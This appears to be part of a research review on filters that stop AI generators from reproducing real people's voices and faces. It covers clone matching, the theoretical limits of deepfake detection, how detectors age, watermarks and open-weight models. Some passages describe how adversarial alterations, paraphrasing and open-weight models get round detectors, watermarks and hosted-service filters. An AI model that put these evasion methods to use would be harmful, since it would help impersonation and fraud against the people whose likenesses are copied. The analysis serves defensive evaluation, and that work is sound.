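These are not match rates at a fixed threshold, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose the scores of strangers, clones and the real person follow bell curves of equal width. If the equal error rate is *e*<sub>s</sub> for strangers and *e*<sub>c</sub> for clones, then at a false match rate of one in 1,000 the share of clones that match is

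$$\Phi\left(2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-e_s)-2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-e_c)-3.09\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that leaves one stranger in 1,000 above the threshold. The estimates in the last column use the uncompressed recordings, because an output filter checks the sound before anybody compresses it.

| Compared with the target's own recordings | Equal error rate, all recordings | Equal error rate, uncompressed | Estimated share that match |
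|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Older method joining speech fragments | 49.8% | 52.5% | 86% |
| Three off-the-shelf cloning models | 32–45% | 17–37% | 17–62% |
| Two text-to-speech systems trained on competition data | 28–31% | 14–16% | 11–15% |
| Three voice conversion systems | 10–21% | 4–9% | 0.4–4% |

By the same estimate, 83% of the target's own recordings would match. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so the individual percentages could be far off, but the differences between the rows are too large to be caused by the method.

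The inference therefore holds well for some clones and badly for others. All these attacks scored higher than strangers, so the recogniser detected some likeness to the target in each. But an operator with hundreds of voices on its list would need a stricter threshold than one false match in 1,000, so it would catch fewer clones than the table shows. A better recogniser than the organisers' standard one would catch more.

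### Were these clones unusually easy to match?

The people who made the ASVspoof 5 clones were trying to fool speaker verification, and they could practise on a substitute recogniser with the same basic design as the one that produced these figures. Their clones might therefore match the target's voice better than an ordinary user's would.

Wang and colleagues' database paper gives some reasons to think this effect was small. It describes the contributors' use of the substitutes as modest, probably because adjusting a cloning system takes a lot of work. The three off-the-shelf models, which were trained on other data, matched their targets better than any of the five systems trained on the competition's data. The organisers also kept unsuccessful clones. Three types of clone in the development set had equal error rates of 1.5–2.1%, compared with 1.9% for strangers, so the recogniser distinguished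 them from their targets about as easily as it did strangers.

A filter that let those weak clones through would have missed a likeness only if people would have recognised the target in them. ASVspoof 5 can't show whether they would have, because the organisers recruited no listeners, on grounds of cost. They used software to predict how natural each recording would sound, and by that measure the three off-the-shelf models came close to real speech. But a voice can sound natural without sounding like the target. The older method sounded much less natural because of its audible joins, yet it matched the target best of all, presumably because it consists of the target's own speech.

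Voice clones have improved since 2024. If newer models copy a voice more faithfully, a speaker recogniser should match the clone to the real person more easily, which would help the filter. But the models could be improving mainly on what listeners notice, such as rhythm and accent, while the recogniser relies on other features. A test with listeners who know the voices would show which is happening.

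### What adversarial attacks do to an identity filter

Three of the adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5 altered a clone so that a speaker recogniser would score it as more like the target. The recogniser's equal error rates rose from 16% to 35%, from 28% to 37% and from 10% to 29%. These attacks help with impersonation, but a filter that checks voices against a blocked list would catch such clones more easily.

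An attack aimed at a spoofing detector made one set of clones look more genuine, but it also lowered their equal error rate against the target from 45% to 34%, so they became easier to tell from the real person. This side effect would worry an operator more, because it suggests that an alteration can weaken a speaker match without being designed to. The altered clones also scored much lower for predicted naturalness, so they may have lost some of the likeness for human listeners too.

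None of the 16 attacks in ASVspoof 5 tried to keep a voice recognisable to people while hiding it from a speaker recogniser. The competition therefore does not directly measure how well an identity filter resists deliberate evasion, even though nearly half the attacks were adversarial.

The VoicePrivacy competitions, in which participants disguise voices to prevent recognisers from identifying the speakers, come closer. The latest edition strengthens the recogniser by training it on a large amount of converted and disguised speech, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026). It also includes languages other than English for the first time, whereas ASVspoof has used only English. But a disguised voice, unlike a clone meant to evade a filter, doesn't have to sound like the person.

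### What an operator can borrow

Operators should be careful about reusing the winning systems as identity filters. The Track 2 winners combined a speaker recogniser with spoofing detectors to produce one score, which is high only for genuine recordings of the right person. A clone of a protected singer should score low on such a system. A filter that blocked only high scores would therefore let the clone through, and would do so more often the better the system performed on Track 2.

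The Track 2 scoring encouraged this emphasis by giving accepted clones a weight of 0.84 and accepted strangers only 0.16. The winning system in the open condition used 12 spoofing detectors and one speaker recogniser. Progress in Track 2 is therefore weak evidence of whether speaker recognisers have become better at matching clones to people.

The competition's methods are more useful. ASVspoof tests detectors on attacks that were not in their training data. An operator can likewise exclude one voice model entirely when setting a filter's threshold, then test the filter on that model. Splitting one model's outputs between the two steps would not show how well the filter handles the next release. Operators can also follow ASVspoof in trying to remove accidental clues from the test data. If every test clone of a politician has the echo of a large hall because the reference recordings came from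 parliament, the filter may match the echo rather than the voice.

Compression affects a filter when it degrades the reference recordings or the audio users upload. In ASVspoof 5, the speaker recogniser's equal error rate at distinguishing one real speaker from another rose from 2.2% to 6.0% when the audio was compressed. The generated output is clean when the filter checks it, but the only available recordings of a public figure may be old broadcasts or phone interviews. Asking people for a good recording when they opt out would remove much of this problem.

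The cost formula also transfers, with different numbers. For an identity filter, let the first error be a false block and the second a missed likeness. If one output in 10,000 shows a protected person and a missed likeness does 100 times as much harm as a false block, then

$$\beta=\frac{1\times 0.9999}{100\times 0.0001}\approx 100$$

With these invented values, a filter that caught every protected person but wrongly blocked 1% of everything else would have a cost of 1, the same as no filter. If a missed likeness did 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, as it might for a sexual fake or a fraudulent call, β would be about 1 and the same filter would be well worth using. The operator already has to choose these values whenever it sets a threshold, and writing them down would let others dispute them.

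Operators have one advantage over competition entrants, who had to detect fakes from systems they had never used. An operator can make as many clones of volunteers' voices as it likes with its own model, and it knows whose voice each one copies. It can ask the volunteers' friends which clones they recognise and use those to set the filter's threshold before the model goes on sale.

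## Whether detection can keep ahead of generation

Many people expect software to lose the ability to catch AI-made likenesses as generators improve. They argue that detectors can rely only on differences between generated output and real recordings, that these differences are shrinking, and that detection must fail once they are gone.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the second step into a mathematical limit. They were writing about text, but the result holds for any two kinds of data, including real and synthetic speech:

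$$\text{AUROC}\ \le\ \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real recording. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, across all sets of possible recordings, between the chance that a fake falls in the set and the chance that a real recording does. It is 0 if fakes and real recordings are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

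By this definition, the share of fakes that a detector flags at any threshold can exceed the share of real recordings it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags 1% of real recordings can therefore catch at most 1% plus TV of the fakes. Averaging this limit over all false alarm rates gives the formula. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most fakes a detector can catch at a 1% false alarm rate |
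|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more in practice, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 could still miss half the fakes when its false alarm rate is limited to 1%.

The first step of the argument, that TV keeps shrinking, is an empirical claim that is hard to check. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, using a simplified version of its text, and found that the larger models came closer to human writing. They acknowledge that the true distance is extremely difficult to measure, and it would hardly be easier for video.

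### More samples and deliberate marks

One reply is that a detector may have more than one sample. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that if the samples are independent, the total variation distance between collections from the two sources approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the sources are identical.

Suppose the total variation distance between real and fake clips is 0.2, and a detector flags 60% of fake clips and 40% of real ones. It is right about a single clip 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent clips from one source is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 clips about 98%. If the distance were half as large, the same accuracy would require about four times as many clips.

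This helps a platform investigate an account that has posted hundreds of videos, but it helps much less when somebody receives one forged phone call. A detector can split a long call into many clips, but the clips share a voice, a microphone and a generator, so they provide less information than the same number of independent recordings would.

The other reply is that developers can deliberately make generated output differ from real output by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find but people don't notice. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated output can be high for a watermarked model, even if its output otherwise closely imitates real output. Their limit on detection then hardly constrains a detector that knows the pattern, but this only applies to generators whose developers add a watermark.

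### How detectors have aged

Detectors have done badly on new fakes, though not necessarily because the fakes have become indistinguishable from real recordings. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists and fact-checkers. The researchers labelled the material by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out anything they couldn't classify. They then ran three openly available detectors for each medium, trained some of them further on 60% of the collection, and tested those on the rest.

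| AUROC | Older test sets | 2024 collection | 2024 collection, after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores they list show a fall of about 41%. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

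The audio row is evidence against the pessimistic explanation. An AUROC of 0.92 is possible only if TV is at least 0.6, so real and fake clips in this collection were far apart. The original detectors performed close to chance because they had learned the wrong differences. Some of the distance may have nothing to do with synthesis, since real and fake clips can also differ in background music or where they were posted. The audio labels also favoured the detectors, because when the researchers couldn't settle a clip from its sources, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. However, people tended to submit media they found hard to judge, so the collection was probably harder to classify than a random sample of fakes.

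Detectors showed the same weakness in a newer test on video. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 real clips of one person speaking and generated 2,420 synthetic counterparts with seven recent models. Nine published detectors scored AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with 0.76–0.94 on an earlier collection. All nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, whereas the new models generate the whole scene. The two detectors analysed in more detail both did over 20 points worse on videos from commercial models than on those from open ones.

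People watching the clips without sound identified 52.6% of the fakes and called only 24% of the real clips fake. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, but viewers were 28.6 percentage points more likely to call a fake clip fake than a real one. That gap means the total variation distance (TV) must be at least about 0.29. Their answers correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.64, higher than eight of the nine detectors achieved, so viewers evidently noticed differences that most of the software missed.

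The best evidence that detectors can keep up comes from speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that a detector was right 94.5% of the time on 138 speech systems, compared with 95.5% on 13 older systems in a 2021 study. It did worst on two recent families of speech model, at about 84%. The 2026 detector was the researchers' own, trained on public and internal data. Most of the test fakes came from public collections, so its training data may have included output from some of the test systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, one of the cloning companies that Consumer Reports assessed. The result suggests that a team can maintain its detector's accuracy by continually updating it, but a detector that isn't updated would probably do much worse.

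Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, reported a detector with an equal error rate of 0.83% on cloning systems it had trained on and 24.84% on eight others, though the second test had only 326 recordings. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on 53,628 recordings, including some from newer voice systems, and also found a substantial gap. The ASVspoof 5 detectors also lost accuracy on unfamiliar recordings, including some with older fakes, so new generators are not the only problem.

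So far, outdated training explains more of the failures than any mathematical limit does. This is only partly reassuring, because a detector that needs new examples will always be weakest just after a new generator comes out.

### Why a better likeness should be easier to match

The operator of a generator already knows that the output is synthetic, so its identity filter only has to recognise the person. That should get easier as the output becomes more realistic.

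The definition of TV shows why. Let TV now be the distance between clones of a senator's voice and real recordings of her. A speaker recogniser with a fixed threshold accepts some set of recordings as hers, so

$$\bigl|P(\text{match}\mid\text{clone})-P(\text{match}\mid\text{real})\bigr|\ \le\ \text{TV}$$

If a recogniser matches 95% of a speaker's real recordings, and the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and cloned recordings is 0.2, it must match at least 75% of the clones. At a TV of 0, the recogniser matches clones exactly as often as real recordings, while a spoofing detector can only guess which are which. For poorer clones with a TV of 0.6, the guaranteed minimum falls to 35%, though the actual rate could be much higher.

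*Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a 2026 audio contest in which teams in the generation part score points for voice clones that sound like the target speaker and evade detectors. The more a clone sounds like the target speaker, the more easily a filter should match it, if that speaker is on the filter's list.

Recent measurements on cloned voices partly support the idea. Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open systems and tested whether a speaker recogniser accepted the clones as the real people. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) compared clones of 120 Japanese voice actors with recordings of about 1,100 actors. The rows for Kato below cover the system whose clones matched best.

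| Test | Threshold | Clones matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, general recogniser | 0.01% false acceptance | 43%, 56% and 83% |
| Kato, general recogniser | Equal error rate | 68% |
| Kato, general recogniser | About 1% false acceptance | 14% |
| Kato, recogniser trained on voice actors | Equal error rate | 82% |
| Kato, recogniser trained on voice actors | About 1% false acceptance | 57% |

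Hong and colleagues present their figures as a danger to banks, but for an identity filter the same figures are the share of clones it would catch. If the 0.01% false-match rate held for every comparison, a filter with 300 voices on its list would wrongly block about 3% of other voices and still miss between 17% and 57% of the clones.

Kato's figures are probably lower because the voices were harder to tell apart and the clones were less faithful. Voice actors have similar training and each performs in many styles, and Kato found that software confused their voices with one another several times as often as it did those of members of the public. The system in the table also had at most 12 seconds of speech per person, while Hong and colleagues gave their cloning systems 20 minutes.

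Kato also compared five versions of another open cloning system. With the recogniser trained on voice actors, the match rate rose from 2.9% for the oldest version to 64.2% for the newest, as one would expect if better clones are easier to match. However, Kato judged the clones' faithfulness mainly by their similarity scores, checked against a second recogniser, and clones that score higher will match more often almost by definition. Listeners who knew the actors would have to confirm that the newer clones also sounded more like them.

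### Faces from current image models

Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, measured how closely current image models reproduce a face from a user's photograph. For each of the roughly 300 people in their benchmark, they averaged the embeddings of several real photographs and computed the cosine similarity between that average and each generated face.

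| Average similarity to the real person | OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | Google's Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New picture from a reference photograph | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Edit of an existing picture | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Large faces | about 0.71 | about 0.70 |
| Faces under a tenth of the picture's height | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| After four edits in a row | 0.53 | 0.50 |

These scores are mostly higher than the 0.5 or so that Verma and colleagues found for the best-imitated celebrities in older models. But the older models worked from names alone, and comparing a face with an average of several photographs tends to raise its score, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

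At loose thresholds, most of the generated faces counted as matches. Ren and colleagues do not report how many strangers would have matched at the same thresholds, so readers can't calculate a filter's error rates from their curves. The scores for small faces and repeated edits suggest that a filter would do worse on group scenes and on pictures a user has revised several times. Repeated edits probably make the face look less like the person, in which case some of the low scores would be correct.

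Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells an add-on that stores a profile of a person's face and uses it to keep generated pictures faithful to that person. With the add-on, GPT-Image-2's average score for new pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The add-on would give users better likenesses, and the higher scores would also make those likenesses easier for a filter to catch.

In a separate test, ten people and others who knew them personally compared pictures without knowing which system had made them. They preferred the add-on's pictures, which also had higher similarity scores. This is some evidence that pictures with higher scores look more like the person to people who know that person. But the raters also considered picture quality and whether the system had followed instructions, and the company was testing its own product.

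### Where better generation doesn't help

Recognisers learn mostly from real recordings, and clones can differ from those systematically. The embeddings of Kato's clones of one actor were usually closest to those of other clones of the same actor, so they had captured who the target was. But the clones as a group lay slightly apart from real speech, and a simple classifier using only the embeddings could distinguish the two with 73–86% accuracy. Passing both through the same audio compression did not remove the gap, nor did having the clones speak the same words as the real clips.

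Such a gap can push a good clone below a threshold that works for real speech. An operator that clones volunteers' voices to set its threshold could also measure the gap and adjust everyone's stored references to account for it. Kato recommends this correction but did not test it. Part of the gap was specific to each cloning system, so the operator would probably have to measure it again for every new model.

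Stylised likenesses raise a different problem because they are meant to differ from photographs. A better generator can produce a better caricature of a president without bringing it any closer to the stored reference. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) warns that ArcFace similarity is an imperfect measure of identity, especially under strong stylisation. Ren and colleagues add that people also recognise each other by build, posture and signs of age, which a face embedding largely ignores. A model that learns to reproduce a politician's slouch could make him recognisable from behind, with no face for the filter to compare.

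Listeners are an uncertain standard too. Kato describes a preliminary study of an online performer's regular viewers, 56% of whom accepted another speaker's voice as the performer's, although recognition software easily told the two voices apart. If a voice counts as a likeness when the audience hears it as one, a filter can miss a likeness even when its recogniser correctly distinguishes the two speakers.

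Better generation does nothing for people who aren't on the list. Their risk simply grows as clones become more convincing.

False matches don't disappear either. Kato tested for them on a small scale by comparing the actors' recordings with 60 invented voices, generated from written descriptions with no real person as a model. Neither ElevenLabs nor OpenAI has published such a test. At the loose equal-error threshold, the voice-actor recogniser matched seven of the invented voices to a real actor and the general recogniser matched ten. No voice was matched by both, so a filter that required both recognisers to agree would have blocked none of the 60, but it would also have missed any clone that only one of them recognised.

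Some of these false matches occur because many people have similar voices. Kato cloned the voices of 65 actors who were not in the comparison set, and the general recogniser wrongly matched about half the clones to someone in it. It did the same with 49% of the actors' real recordings. More realistic synthesis can't remove errors that the recogniser also makes on real speech.

### Models that no output filter covers

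All of this assumes a hosted service. The three open-weight models in Sony AI's benchmark did not refuse any requests. Some open-weight models come with a safety filter, but users can run the model without it, and it may not cover likenesses. Hoag and colleagues cite earlier research in which Stable Diffusion's supplied filter did not restrict pictures of politicians.

To make DF26, Shykula and colleagues used four commercial video models through a hosted platform and ran three open models themselves. They used only the open models for the category of official statements, to avoid breaking the platform's terms. They made some of those videos by animating the first frame of real footage, most of which showed politicians and other public figures. In the two categories they requested from the commercial models, the services rejected only six of about 800 requests, so the platform's terms limited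 the use of those models more than refusals did.

The open models are not far behind the commercial ones in quality. On a public leaderboard where viewers choose between pairs of videos, the best commercial model in the study was about 100 points ahead of the best open one in August 2026. By the usual formula for such ratings, viewers would prefer the commercial video about 64% of the time. The researchers used hardware that most households don't have, and a five-second clip took 3 to 33 minutes to generate. Voices need much less computing power, and Hong and colleagues estimate that one consumer graphics card can train the models they used in under two hours.

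Improving a hosted service's filter protects people from users who lack the equipment, skill or patience to run a model themselves. Most people who would make a humiliating picture on impulse are probably in this group. A better filter offers little protection from an organised fraud group, which can use an open model for the one step that a hosted service would refuse.

### Checks after release

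Once a fake has left the generator, other people's software has to detect it. OpenAI attaches metadata to pictures from Images 2.5 using C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of where a file came from. It also embeds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, in the picture itself. The watermark is applied to pictures made in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and through its developer interface. OpenAI calls the two methods complementary and acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance". Its safety document for Images 2.5 gives no detection rate for either mark after someone has cropped, compressed or edited a picture.

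Kato describes the limits of both kinds of mark for cloned voices. A signed record is good evidence that a file came from a particular service, but its absence proves nothing, and converting a file to another format routinely strips the record. A watermark in the sound survives conversion better, but a generator's developers have to choose to add one. The marks don't protect somebody whose voice was cloned with a model that adds neither.

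Published attacks on text watermarks show that detectors can also miss watermarked output. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut a watermark detector's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false alarm rate. They also showed that people could write text that a detector would wrongly attribute to a watermarked model. These figures don't apply to SynthID in images, where both the method and the medium are different, but they are a reason to run similar tests on it.

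Platforms can search for a person's face, since even a perfect watermark doesn't identify who is in a picture. YouTube, for example, lets people enrol their faces to find videos that may contain an AI-made version of them and request removal. This can catch fakes from any generator, including an open-weight model run at home. Like a blocklist, it protects only people who have enrolled, and it doesn't cover private messages.

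A platform also has a harder decision than a generator's operator, because it hosts a singer's real interviews along with fakes of her. A good face matcher will find both, so the platform must then tell real from synthetic, which gets harder as generators improve. Suppose face matching finds 10,000 real clips of the singer and ten fakes. The best detector in DF26 had an equal error rate of 35.9%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would flag six or seven of the fakes and about 3,600 real clips. A watermark would help with any fakes that carried one.

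Platforms have more time than a generator, which must decide while the user waits. They can send doubtful cases to a person, as Kato recommends, and software can help choose which ones. In Kato's tests, setting aside the half of the recordings about which the general recogniser was least confident cut its rate of misidentified speakers from 13.3% to 4.4%. Someone would still have to judge the half that was set aside, and Kato did not test whether people would do any better.
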